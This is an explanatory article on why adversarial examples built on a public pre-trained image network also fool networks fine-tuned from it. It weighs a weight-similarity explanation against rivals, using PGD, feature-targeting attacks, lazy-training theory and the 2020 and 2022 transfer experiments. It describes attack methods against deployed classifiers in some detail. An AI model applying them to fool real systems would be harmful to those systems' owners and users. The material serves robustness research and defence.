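# Why attacks on a pre-trained network also fool networks fine-tuned from it: the weight-similarity explanation and its rivals

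## Pre-trained networks, transferred networks and attacks that work on both

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class, such as each breed of dog. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually sets negative results to zero, and passes the results on. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights many thousands of times to reduce its errors.

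A network's features are the numbers its inner layers produce for a given image, and each number is the activation of one neuron. The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features from the penultimate layer, the last layer before it. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Training a large network from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing time, so developers often start from a pre-trained network, which somebody else has trained on a large data set and published. For images, the usual data set is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced which models descend from which. A single IBM language model had 146 recorded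 descendants over five generations, many of them compressed copies and others fine-tuned for new purposes. Hugging Face (2026) has since reported more than 2 million public models. Everyone who downloads a published network has the same weights, including anyone who wants to fool the systems built on it.

### Building a transferred network

The new task usually has its own classes, so the developer replaces the output layer with a new one that has random weights and produces one score per new class. The methods differ in how they treat the layers below it.

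In linear probing, the developer freezes all the pre-trained weights and trains only the new output layer. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, starting from its pre-trained value and usually moving in small steps. Fine-tuning tends to be slightly more accurate when the test images resemble the training images. In experiments from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), it averaged 85.1% accuracy on such images, against 82.9% for linear probing. On images that did not resemble the training images, linear probing did better, averaging 66.2% against 59.3% for fine-tuning.

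Plain fine-tuning has little in it to keep the weights near where they began. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that the standard precaution against overfitting, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, actually pulls them towards zero and so away from the pre-trained values. Their alternative, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), penalises distance from the start instead. Write w for the weights that the two networks have in common, w⁰ for their pre-trained values and v for the weights of the new output layer. Training then minimises

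error on the new task + (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖v‖²

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length and α and β set the strength of each penalty. The output layer has no pre-trained counterpart, so its weights get the ordinary pull towards zero.

A year later, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019) argued in *DELTA* that keeping weights similar is only an indirect way to keep behaviour similar. Because networks have so much redundancy, they proposed constraining the layers' outputs instead of the weights. DELTA feeds each training image through both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned network and penalises the squared difference between their features, counting a feature more heavily if removing it from the pre-trained network would hurt accuracy on the new task. However, DELTA still starts fine-tuning from the pre-trained weights, so comparing it with L2-SP does not separate the effect of similar features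 from the effect of similar weights.

The remaining option is to retrain from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the new data. With a small data set, this gives much lower accuracy than fine-tuning. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) tested both methods on an 18-layer image network, using photographs of people performing 40 kinds of action. Full fine-tuning reached 77% accuracy and retraining reached 52%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reuse weights, even if doing so makes their networks easier to attack.

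### Inputs altered to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too faint to notice could make image classifiers mislabel photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which makes them different from random noise.

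A change usually counts as "small" if no pixel's value changes by more than a fixed cap. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the cap is 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 may end anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. The attacker then looks for a change within the cap that makes the network's error as large as possible.

The standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established as the benchmark attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD first computes the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the error fastest. It then moves every pixel a small fixed step up or down, according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. If a step takes a pixel past the cap, to 0.54 in the example, PGD moves it back to 0.53, which is the "projection". This cycle often repeats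 dozens of times. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that PGD sometimes runs for thousands of rounds when the network is hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar error levels, which is some evidence that other gradient-based attacks would find little that PGD misses.

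Computing an input gradient requires the network's weights, but an attack built from that gradient can also fool other networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one classifier of handwritten digits and tested them on others they had trained separately. The second classifier misclassified between 2% and 87% of the examples, depending on the pair. Attack transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, though sharing them might make transfer more frequent or more reliable.

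### An attacker who holds only the pre-trained network

The attacker in this setting has full access to the pre-trained network, including its weights, but has no access to the transferred network's weights or training data and cannot send it inputs to observe its outputs. In the terms of the US standards agency NIST (2025), the attack is white-box (made with full knowledge) on the pre-trained network and relies on transferability to reach the transferred one. Attackers who rely on transferability usually have to train a stand-in for their target first. Here they can use the pre-trained network as the stand-in, because the target's developer started from a network that anyone can download.

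Researchers still work with this setting. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, whose inputs must stay effective after fine-tuning. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) applies the setting to networks that process EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and concludes that keeping the transferred network's weights private does not necessarily protect it.

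Ordinary PGD raises the error on the correct class, but the pre-trained network may not have that class. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, give the example of a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a transferred network for STL10, a small data set with ten. An attack that changes the predicted ImageNet class does not determine which of the ten STL10 scores will be highest. They therefore fine-tuned a second network from the same ImageNet network, on a data set whose ten labels they treated as matching STL10's, and attacked that one. This only helps an attacker who knows the new task and has labelled data for a similar one.

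Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, used no labels and targeted the penultimate layer. Their attack relies on the output layer computing each class's score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Suppose the new task has two classes, and the output layer multiplies neuron i by 0.03 for class 1 and by 0.01 for class 2. If neuron i is at 10 and all the other neurons are at zero, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, and softmax gives class 1 a probability of 55%. If neuron i rises to 1,000, the scores become 30 and 10. Softmax depends exponentially on the gap between scores, so the odds for class 1 are now about 485 million to one. The attacker doesn't know the weights but doesn't need to, because some class will have the largest weight on that neuron, and an extreme activation makes the network choose that class.

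Rezaei and Liu searched for inputs that raise one neuron in the penultimate layer to 1,000 and keep the others at or below zero. They started with VGG Face, a public network for recognising 2,622 people, and trained new output layers on it for small groups of other people. With five people in the group, 88% of the crafted inputs were classified as one of the five with more than 99% confidence, compared with 13% of photographs of strangers. With twenty people, the figure for crafted inputs was 79%.

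These results need a large qualification because Rezaei and Liu set no cap on the changes and, in their main experiments, began from a blank image, so the inputs were not slightly altered photographs. The activations were also far outside the natural range. On ordinary faces, the largest neuron activation averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47. When Rezaei and Liu aimed for an activation of 50 instead of 1,000, the attack almost completely stopped working.

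Chin and colleagues turned the idea into an adversarial attack in the usual sense, and theirs is the version that matters for what follows. Let x be a clean image, d the change to it, and f(x + d) the penultimate-layer features that the pre-trained network computes for the altered image. Let t be a target vector with 1,000 in the first place and 0 everywhere else. The attacker looks for the d that

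minimises ‖f(x + d) − t‖², with no pixel of d larger than B.

They solved this with 40 rounds of PGD. The target of 1,000 mainly sets a direction, since a capped change is unlikely to reach it. Suppose every neuron starts at 2. Raising the first neuron then reduces the squared distance at a rate of 2 × 998 = 1,996 per unit, while pushing any other neuron towards zero reduces it at a rate of 4. The attack therefore does little more than raise the first neuron as far as the cap allows. Its success criterion is also looser than the original's, because any wrong answer counts, even if the transferred network is not confident in it. The attack can backfire if the correct class is the one that gains most from the first neuron.

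Chin and colleagues set the cap B to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel nearly black or nearly white. Their success rates are therefore for visible distortions and might be much lower under a stricter cap. Still, the attack fooled fully fine-tuned networks as well as linear probes. The argument about weighted sums does not by itself predict the result for fully fine-tuned networks, because it assumes that the transferred network computes the same features as the pre-trained one.

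Later attacks also target features. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) alter an image until the pre-trained network gives it nearly the same features as a second image they have chosen. A transferred network that still relies on those features should then put both images in the same class. Across ten pre-trained networks, the average share of altered images assigned to the chosen image's class ranged from 61% to 100%, depending on the data sets.

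### Measuring success and similarity

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that a network misclassifies once an attacker has altered them. If a transferred network classifies 80 of 100 clean test images correctly and misclassifies 60 of those 80 after the attack, the rate is 60/80, or 75%. The rate excludes the 20 images that the network got wrong when clean. This matters when comparing training methods, because a network retrained from scratch makes more mistakes on clean images, and the attack did not cause those mistakes. Rezaei and Liu instead reported what they called effectiveness, the share of crafted inputs that trigger any class with a given confidence, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the attack success rates in later studies.

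Weight distance is the Euclidean length of the difference between two networks' weights. If a network has only three weights, which change from 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0 to 0.6, −0.8 and 2.2 during fine-tuning, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.09, and the weight distance is the square root of that, 0.3. The calculation is the same for a real network with millions of weights. It must leave out the new output layer, because the pre-trained network has no corresponding weights.

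Feature distance is calculated the same way, using the features each network computes. If an image produces the features 3, 0 and 1 in the pre-trained network and 1, 1 and 3 in the transferred one, the differences are −2, 1 and 2, and the distance for that image is 3. If a second image gives a distance of 1, the average over the two is 2. Chin and colleagues averaged over the training images and the network's layers.

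The distance between two networks' weights and the distance between their penultimate-layer features usually rise and fall together, because a network that starts from the pre-trained weights and barely changes them will compute much the same features. But swapping two neurons in an early layer, along with all their connections, can make the weight distance large while leaving the penultimate-layer features exactly the same. Two networks that were not designed to share weights or features may also learn the same flaws from similar data. Any of these similarities could explain why an attack made on a pre-trained network also works on a transferred one. Fine-tuning tends to produce all of them at once, so it is unclear which one is responsible.

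## Why networks with similar weights should share attacks

The weight-similarity explanation began as a conjecture. Chin and colleagues found that their attack often fooled fine-tuned networks but rarely fooled networks retrained from scratch. They suggested that a fine-tuned network is vulnerable because it starts from the pre-trained network's weights and therefore resembles that network.

The suggestion has a stronger and a weaker version. In the distance version, a small distance between the two networks' weights causes attacks to transfer, so all that matters is how close the fine-tuned network's weights end up to the pre-trained ones. In the initialisation version, attacks transfer because the networks share starting weights and training preserves some properties of those weights. A small distance is then only a sign that many of these properties remain. The two versions make different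 predictions when fine-tuning moves the weights a long way without disturbing whatever the attack exploits. The attack should usually fail on such a network if the distance version is right, and usually work if the initialisation version is right.

Two findings support the explanation. Chin and colleagues found that attacks transferred less between networks whose weights were further apart, and *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong effect of shared pre-training. But networks that start from the same weights also tend to stay close together, so neither finding shows which of the explanation's two versions is correct.

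### How much weight change an attack can survive

The simplest argument for the distance version assumes that both networks have the same layers and the same classes. An attacker has altered an image so that the pre-trained network's margin on it is −k. Now imagine moving the weights in a straight line from their pre-trained values to the transferred network's values. Suppose that the margin on this one altered image never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Over the whole weight distance D, the margin can then rise by at most L × D, so

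transferred network's margin ≤ −k + L × D.

The attack must succeed if the right-hand side is below zero, which happens when D is less than k/L. With k = 2 and L = 0.5, the threshold is 4. At a distance of 3, the margin is at most −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the attack must transfer. At a distance of 5, the margin is at most −2 + 2.5 = +0.5, so the attack may or may not transfer.

A stronger attack survives more fine-tuning. If the attacker pushes the pre-trained network's margin down to −4, the threshold in the example doubles to 8. An attack that stops as soon as the pre-trained network makes a mistake has a k close to zero, so even slight fine-tuning might undo it.

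Transferred networks usually have a new output layer, so the pre-trained network has no margin on the new task. The argument still works for features. Take the pre-trained network's layers and put the transferred network's output layer on top. Let −k be this hybrid's margin on the altered image, c the correct class and j the wrong class with the highest score. The output layer computes the two scores using weight vectors v_c and v_j. The hybrid and the transferred network differ only in the features that reach this layer. If those features change by at most M per unit of weight distance, the gap between the two scores changes by at most

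‖v_c − v_j‖ × M × D.

The product ‖v_c − v_j‖ × M therefore replaces L. If the two weight vectors are 2 apart and M is 0.25, the product is 0.5 and the thresholds are the same as before.

The attacker cannot calculate k without the new output layer, so they push one penultimate-layer neuron as high as possible in the hope that k will be large. In linear probing, D is zero and the hybrid is the transferred network itself, so the attack's success depends only on whether k is large. In full fine-tuning, the attack must also work despite the change in features.

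### Why the guarantee rarely covers deep networks

The example used a convenient value of L. In a deep network, a small change to an early weight changes the next layer's input, and that layer can enlarge the difference before passing it on. If each of 17 later layers doubles the difference, it is 131,072 times larger at the output.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, give an earlier bound for plain networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Let N be the number of layers, W the largest number of neurons in a layer, R the most that any layer can enlarge its input, and p the largest pixel value. The outputs then change by at most

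(W × p + 1) × W × N² × R^(N−1)

times the largest change in any single weight. For 18 layers, 512 neurons per layer, doubling at each layer and pixels that run up to 1, this comes to about 11 trillion. No single weight can change by more than D, so 11 trillion is a valid value of L. With k = 2, transfer is guaranteed only if D is below about a fifth of a trillionth.

This calculation is extremely pessimistic because it assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights in the most damaging direction and that every layer enlarges the change as much as possible. The true L for a particular image and fine-tuning run could be far smaller, but nobody can work it out from the size of the network.

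Rescaling neurons, like swapping them, can increase the weight distance without changing what a network does. In a network that sets negative values to zero, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output the same. Gonon and colleagues show that such rescaling can make bounds based on ordinary distance arbitrarily loose. They instead multiply the weights along each path from input to output and compare the products, which rescaling does not affect. But their bound requires that no weight changes sign, and fine-tuning doesn't ensure that.

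The margin argument shows that attacks transfer between networks that are close enough. It doesn't show that a fine-tuned network is close enough to the pre-trained one, which depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how that changes the features.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured the movement in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They started some networks from ImageNet weights and others from random weights, then trained both kinds on 50,000 images from each of four data sets. One contained chest X-rays showing five conditions. The others contained photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings of the same 345 kinds of object. They reported these weight distances, rounded here:

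| New task | Fine-tuned to pre-trained | Retrained to pre-trained | Between two fine-tuned | Between two retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 598 | 200 | 255 |
| Clip art | 157 | 812 | 178 | 822 |
| Hand drawings | 195 | 785 | 219 | 777 |
| Photographs | 165 | 797 | 193 | 815 |

On every task, the fine-tuned network was much closer to the pre-trained network than the retrained one was. On the three object data sets, it was also closer to the pre-trained network than to a second fine-tuned network. If the distance version is right, an attacker targeting a fine-tuned network on those three data sets should do better with the public pre-trained network than with another fine-tuned network.

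The distances are short only by comparison. With D = 157 and k = 2, the margin bound guarantees transfer only if L is below about 0.013. The comparison also makes the changes from fine-tuning look somewhat smaller than they are, because two independent sets of random weights are far apart before any training.

Neyshabur and colleagues also examined whether the networks lie in the same loss basin. Loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a different setting of the weights. A loss basin, in their sense, is a low region where the loss stays nearly constant along straight lines between points and rises outside the region. To test whether two networks share a basin, they blended the networks' weights in varying proportions and measured how well each blend performed. If the blends do much worse than both originals, a barrier separates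 the networks.

They generally found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, and some blends were slightly more accurate than either original. Blending networks fine-tuned on different object data sets, such as photographs and clip art, also improved accuracy. In the basins they measured for the object data sets, the test error typically varied by about half a percentage point or less. Networks trained from random weights were separated by clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when two networks started from the same random weights. Shared starting weights alone therefore don't put networks in one basin, so the pre-training must also contribute.

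Sharing a basin makes shared attacks plausible, but Neyshabur and colleagues tested no attacks. Their blends performed well on average on ordinary images, but the margin on a single altered image could still change sign between one network and the other. The networks' mistakes on unaltered images are a slightly closer comparison. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks had about 84% of their mistakes in common, while two retrained networks had about 87%. The retrained networks had more chances to overlap because they made many more mistakes, but the overlap still shows that networks can fail on the same images without a shared pre-trained start.

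The chest X-ray networks show another gap in the argument. Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using a score that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from rotation and overall scale). The first layer of the fine-tuned X-ray network scored 0.62 against the pre-trained network, but the last block of layers scored only 0.05. The last block of the network fine-tuned on clip art scored 0.50. The X-ray network's weights were less than half as far from the pre-trained weights as a retrained network's were, yet its final features had little in common with the pre-trained network's. An attack aimed at the penultimate layer could easily fail on the X-ray network.

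Fine-tuning doesn't always lead to one basin either. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned from the language model BERT. The networks started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in their random output layers and the order of the training data. When trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they fell into two groups with barriers between them. Networks in one group relied largely on whether the sentences used the same words, while those in the other relied more on grammar. The groups behaved differently on sentences designed to defeat such shortcuts. This shows that networks fine-tuned from the same weights can still have different weaknesses, although the test sentences weren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

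### Training that barely moves the weights

A stronger theoretical argument starts from an extreme case known as lazy training, in which the weights hardly move at all. Very wide networks can train this way because they have so many weights that each needs to change only slightly. Let f(x; w) be the network's output for image x with weights w, and let w⁰ be the starting weights. When w stays close to w⁰,

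f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w⁰) + g(x) · (w − w⁰),

where g(x) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes, calculated at the start. The network can still be a complicated function of the image, but it has become a simple linear function of its weights.

The neural tangent kernel is the product K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′). It measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the output for image x. After lazy training on images x₁ to x_n, the output is approximately

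f(x; w⁰) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_nK(x, x_n).

Training sets only the coefficients a₁ to a_n. The starting network determines everything else, including how each term responds to changes in x. Given the training images and their labels, one can therefore calculate the coefficients, and then the input gradient, without training the network.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used the neural tangent kernel to derive a formula for the best one-step attack on an infinitely wide network. They then tried the attack on wide but finite two-layer networks trained to classify handwritten digits or distinguish cars from planes. Throughout training, the input gradients calculated from the kernel closely matched those of the networks. The kernel attack also reduced accuracy about as much as attacks made with the networks' own weights,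 eventually to zero.

This falls slightly short of strong support for the initialisation version, because in an infinitely wide network with random starting weights, the kernel depends on the architecture and not on which random weights the network got. Two such networks with the same architecture and training data should therefore be vulnerable to much the same attacks, even if their starting weights differ. The particular starting weights matter when they come from pre-training, because the kernel then reflects what the network has already learned. Lazily fine-tuned networks would build their input gradients from this common kernel, with different coefficients for different tasks. This suggests that they would share some attacks, though Tsilivis and Kempe do not prove it.

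Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, come closer to the distance version. They studied two-layer networks with random starting weights and m neurons, and let each neuron's incoming weights move by at most a constant divided by √m. They proved that, for any given image, almost certainly every network within that radius changes its answer after one small step along that network's own input gradient. The proof requires the network to be wide enough for its number of inputs, but not exponentially wide.

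Part of the proof limits how far the input gradient can drift from its starting value. Changing the weights can switch neurons on or off, which changes the gradient abruptly, but within the permitted radius only around √m of the m neurons can switch, on the order of a thousand in a network with a million. The starting gradient has a length of roughly √d, where d is the number of pixels, while the drift stays roughly constant as d grows (leaving aside the component along the image). For a digit image with 784 pixels, the starting gradient would be 28 times as long as the drift if the constants in both estimates were 1.

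Any two networks within the radius would then have nearly parallel input gradients. If both give an image the same label, a step that fools one should usually fool the other. This is an inference, because the theorem covers only attacks on each network along its own gradient.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to resist attacks while keeping the weights within a chosen radius of their starting values, using images of zeros and ones. When the radius was small, the networks stayed vulnerable and classified almost no attacked images correctly. When it was slightly above 25/√m, training could make them completely robust. The experiment did not measure attack transfer, because the starting weights were random and the attacks used each network's own weights.

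The evidence on whether real fine-tuning is lazy is mixed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 14 tasks. Fine-tuning often followed the kernel's predictions when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, which let the model keep its original output layer. The paper's theory requires a sufficiently wide pre-trained network to solve the new task almost perfectly before fine-tuning begins. The transferred image networks in this setting usually have a new output layer with random weights, which breaks that condition. But the paper also cites earlier work that supports the lazy picture, in which a fixed kernel taken from pre-trained weights came within six percentage points of real fine-tuning on several image tasks.

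More recent theoretical results on lazy training also depend on specific conditions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when sufficiently wide language models train from pre-trained weights. In the simplified networks of *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the starting weights determine whether the network trains lazily or learns new features.

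A developer can also enforce laziness. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, analysed a penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights, much like the one in L2-SP. Let λ be the strength of the penalty, t the training time, E the starting error, and S the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights. For a squared-error objective and a constant penalty, they proved that

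D ≤ 2 × S × E × (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ.

If 2 × S × E is 10 and λ is 2, the distance cannot exceed 5, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the limit is 10 × t, or 1,000 when t is 100. The distance may stay well below that limit in ordinary fine-tuning, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A strong penalty can prevent the network from learning the new task well.

### Directions that the training data never uses

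Lazy training requires a small weight distance. The initialisation version can do without one if some weights never receive any training at all.

If a pixel is black in every training image, training never changes the first-layer weights on that pixel, because each step changes a weight in proportion to its pixel's value, and black is zero. A neuron's weight on that pixel that starts at 0.8 is still 0.8 after training. The weight has no effect on normal images, but an attacker who raises the pixel to 0.5 adds 0.4 to the neuron's input. Another network that starts from the same weights and trains on images with the same black pixel will also have the 0.8 weight.

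An unused direction can also be a combination of pixels. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training data, the part of each neuron's weights that responds to the difference between them keeps its initial value.

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a version of this idea for two-layer networks with random starting weights. They assumed that the data leaves some input directions unused and that training changes only the first layer. Under these assumptions, the trained network remains sensitive to changes in the unused directions. If half of its neurons are active for an image and half of the input directions are unused, its output almost certainly has a slope of at least 0.35 in some unused direction.

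They also proved that a small change to an image can exploit this sensitivity if the unused directions sufficiently outnumber the neurons. They built the change from the part of each neuron's weights that lies in the unused directions, adding these parts for neurons with negative output weights and subtracting them for neurons with positive ones. This gives a single direction that can flip the network's answer on any image of the kind it trained on. Only the size and sign of the change depend on the image.

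Everything that determines this direction exists before training starts. Two networks with the same starting weights and the same unused directions should therefore share it, even if they learned different labels and their weights ended up far apart. Melamed and colleagues prove their result for one network at a time, but it is easy to extend to two. Extending it to a transferred network is harder, because the direction depends on the signs of the output weights. In a two-layer network, replacing the output layer could change those signs and make the attack fail. A deeper network keeps its middle layers when it gets a new output layer, so more of the original response might survive, but the theorems don't cover that case.

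The theorems also require directions that the data never uses, but real images use most directions a little. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, contain 3,072 pixel values. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 combinations of these values account for 95% of the variation. The remaining combinations still vary slightly, so training can slowly change the corresponding weights. Most image networks also start by processing small patches. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours has only 147 values, and even a few thousand photographs contain millions of patches, so few directions are likely to remain completely unused. Melamed and colleagues leave such networks to future work.

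The ordinary penalty on large weights also gradually erases the initial values. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent preserves about 97% of an unused weight after 30,000 steps if the penalty strength is 0.0001, but only about 22% if it is 0.005. L2-SP would leave the weight at its initial value. If inherited weights in unused directions cause attack transfer, the choice of penalty should affect how well attacks transfer.

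Melamed and colleagues shrank the initial weights in the first layer of a three-layer network before training it on images of handwritten digits. Attacks along directions in which the images didn't vary then needed larger changes to the input to fool the trained network. Shrinking the weights made almost no difference to attacks confined to directions in which the images did vary, so leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the main reason those attacks work.

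## The 2020 experiments that linked weight distance to attack success

The main experimental support for the weight-similarity explanation comes from a February 2020 paper by Chin and colleagues, revised in 2021. They transferred a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet to five data sets, covering 120 dog breeds, 102 kinds of flower, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and the 40 human actions mentioned earlier. They used five training methods on each data set, then ran the same attack on every network.

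The attack was their capped version of the one by Rezaei and Liu, aimed at the first penultimate-layer neuron. It doesn't depend on the transferred network, so the five networks for a data set faced essentially the same altered images. Differences in success therefore come from the networks themselves and from which clean images each one classified correctly. These are the attack success rates on two of the data sets:

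| Training method | What keeps the network near the pre-trained one | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | All inherited weights frozen | 96% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | Only the starting point | 89% | 14% |
| L2-SP | Starting point and a penalty on weight distance | 94% | 17% |
| DELTA | Starting point and a penalty on differences in features | 96% | 44% |
| Retraining from scratch | Nothing | 6% | 3% |

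Attack success rates were between 3% and 7% for retrained networks on all five data sets, but varied much more for fine-tuned networks. Full fine-tuning gave almost no protection on Dogs, but on Flowers it stopped most of the attacks that worked against linear probing.

The low rates for retraining could partly be a selection effect, but selection can't explain the whole gap between the retrained and fine-tuned networks. A less accurate network may classify only the easy clean images correctly, and those are probably harder to attack. On Actions, the retrained network was right about 52 of every 100 clean images and the fine-tuned one about 77. At a success rate of 7%, the attack fools the retrained network on fewer than four of those 52. Even if that network had classified another 25 images correctly and the attack had fooled it on every one, the success rate would be about 37%, half the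 74% rate against the fine-tuned network.

### Success against the two distances

Chin and colleagues plotted attack success against weight distance and, separately, against feature distance. In both plots, success falls as distance grows, which they took as support for their conjecture.

The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the points come from only five data sets and five methods. Linear probes have a weight distance of zero by construction, while retrained networks are far from the pre-trained one. These two groups would produce a downward trend even if distance made no difference among the networks in between. Retrained networks also differ from the others in ways besides distance that could affect how well attacks transfer. They have never learned from ImageNet's million photographs, they are less accurate, and Chin and colleagues trained them on a separate schedule.

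Mixing data sets also makes it harder to tell whether weight distance affects attack success. The Dogs photographs come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained network can already tell many breeds apart and fine-tuning may not need to change it much. Dog breeds also look alike, so the network may score the correct breed only slightly above the next one, which makes it easier to fool. A fine-tuned Dogs network could therefore be close to the pre-trained network and easy to attack without the closeness being the cause.

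Comparing methods within one data set avoids this problem. On Flowers, attack success fell by 72 percentage points between linear probing and full fine-tuning, but by only 11 more between full fine-tuning and retraining. Yet retraining probably left the weights much farther from the pre-trained ones than fine-tuning did, since it left them four to five times as far away on the three object data sets that Neyshabur and colleagues used. If the same is true of Flowers, most of the drop in success there came with a relatively small change in the weights. On Dogs, almost all of the drop came between full fine-tuning and retraining.

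The margin argument can fit both patterns because its distance threshold varies with the attack and the network. But then weight distance alone does not predict much, because an attack could succeed at a given distance on one data set and fail at the same distance on another. One would also expect both patterns if Flowers required new features and Dogs did not.

### Holding the weights or the features in place

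The comparison between full fine-tuning and L2-SP comes closest to testing weight distance alone. Both methods start from the same weights and train on the same images, so if attacks transfer better when the fine-tuned weights stay closer to the pre-trained ones, they should succeed more often against networks trained with L2-SP.

Attack success rose on four of the five data sets. The clearest case was Actions, where it rose from 74% to 92%. On Dogs it rose from 89% to 94%, and on Flowers by only three points. Birds showed essentially no change. Flowers has about 6,000 test photographs, so if the attack ran on all of them, the choice of test images is unlikely to explain a three-point difference. However, two training runs of the same method could easily differ by that much.

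This is better evidence than the overall trend because it removes most of the differences between fine-tuned and retrained networks. It still can't separate the effect of weights from that of features, because the two tend to change together and the attack acts through the features. It also can't distinguish between the two versions of the weight-similarity explanation, because both predict a rise in attack success. L2-SP shortens the distance, as the distance version requires, but it also preserves more of what the network inherited, including any weights that the new training data never uses.

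Attacks succeeded more often against networks fine-tuned with DELTA than with L2-SP on all five data sets. The gap was large on Flowers, 44% against 17%, but only two points on Dogs, because both rates were close to 100%. On the face of it, this favours shared features over shared weights as the explanation, since DELTA protects the features and L2-SP protects the weights.

However, Chin and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to give good accuracy on the new task, not to make the two methods comparable. DELTA's penalty may have been the stronger constraint. It might even have kept the network closer to the pre-trained weights than L2-SP did, in which case the distance version would also explain why attacks succeeded more often against DELTA. Settling this would require training networks with each method at many penalty strengths and comparing those with the same weight distance.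 If the DELTA networks were still easier to attack, feature similarity would have to affect attack success in a way that weight distance doesn't capture.

DELTA keeps the fine-tuned network's features similar to the pre-trained network's on clean training images, but the attack works if they are similar on altered images, which make one neuron far more active than usual. A fine-tuned network could match the pre-trained one closely on ordinary photographs and still respond quite differently to the altered ones. The feature distances in the plots have the same limitation because they also come from training images.

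### A second study of the same data sets

In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar attack on the same five data sets, using both ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. They reported the share of malicious inputs that each transferred network misclassified, which differs slightly from the attack success rate used elsewhere. For full fine-tuning, that share was above 50% in eight of the ten combinations of network and data set. It was again lowest for retraining, though retrained networks averaged only 58% of the fine-tuned networks' accuracy. DELTA again made networks more vulnerable, with misclassification rates above 75% on ResNet-18.

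They also divided each weight's value after training by its pre-trained value. Most of these ratios were close to 1 for fine-tuned networks, while retrained networks showed much larger changes. Chin and colleagues found the same association, and both findings have the same weakness, because retraining changes many things at once.

The more useful evidence comes from two experiments in which Zhang and colleagues removed weights. One used magnitude pruning, a standard technique, to set the smallest 80% of weights to zero. The attack worked about as well as before, with error rates on malicious inputs averaging 1.06 times those of ordinary fine-tuning.

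That fits poorly with the distance version, because removing so many weights is a substantial change. If the weights followed a bell curve, setting the smallest 80% to zero would move the network by about 59% of the length of its whole weight vector. Two unrelated weight vectors of equal length are about 141% of that length apart. Real weights usually include more extreme values than a bell curve does, so the actual movement was probably smaller. Still, weights can apparently move a fair distance without disturbing the attack, if the network hardly relies on them.

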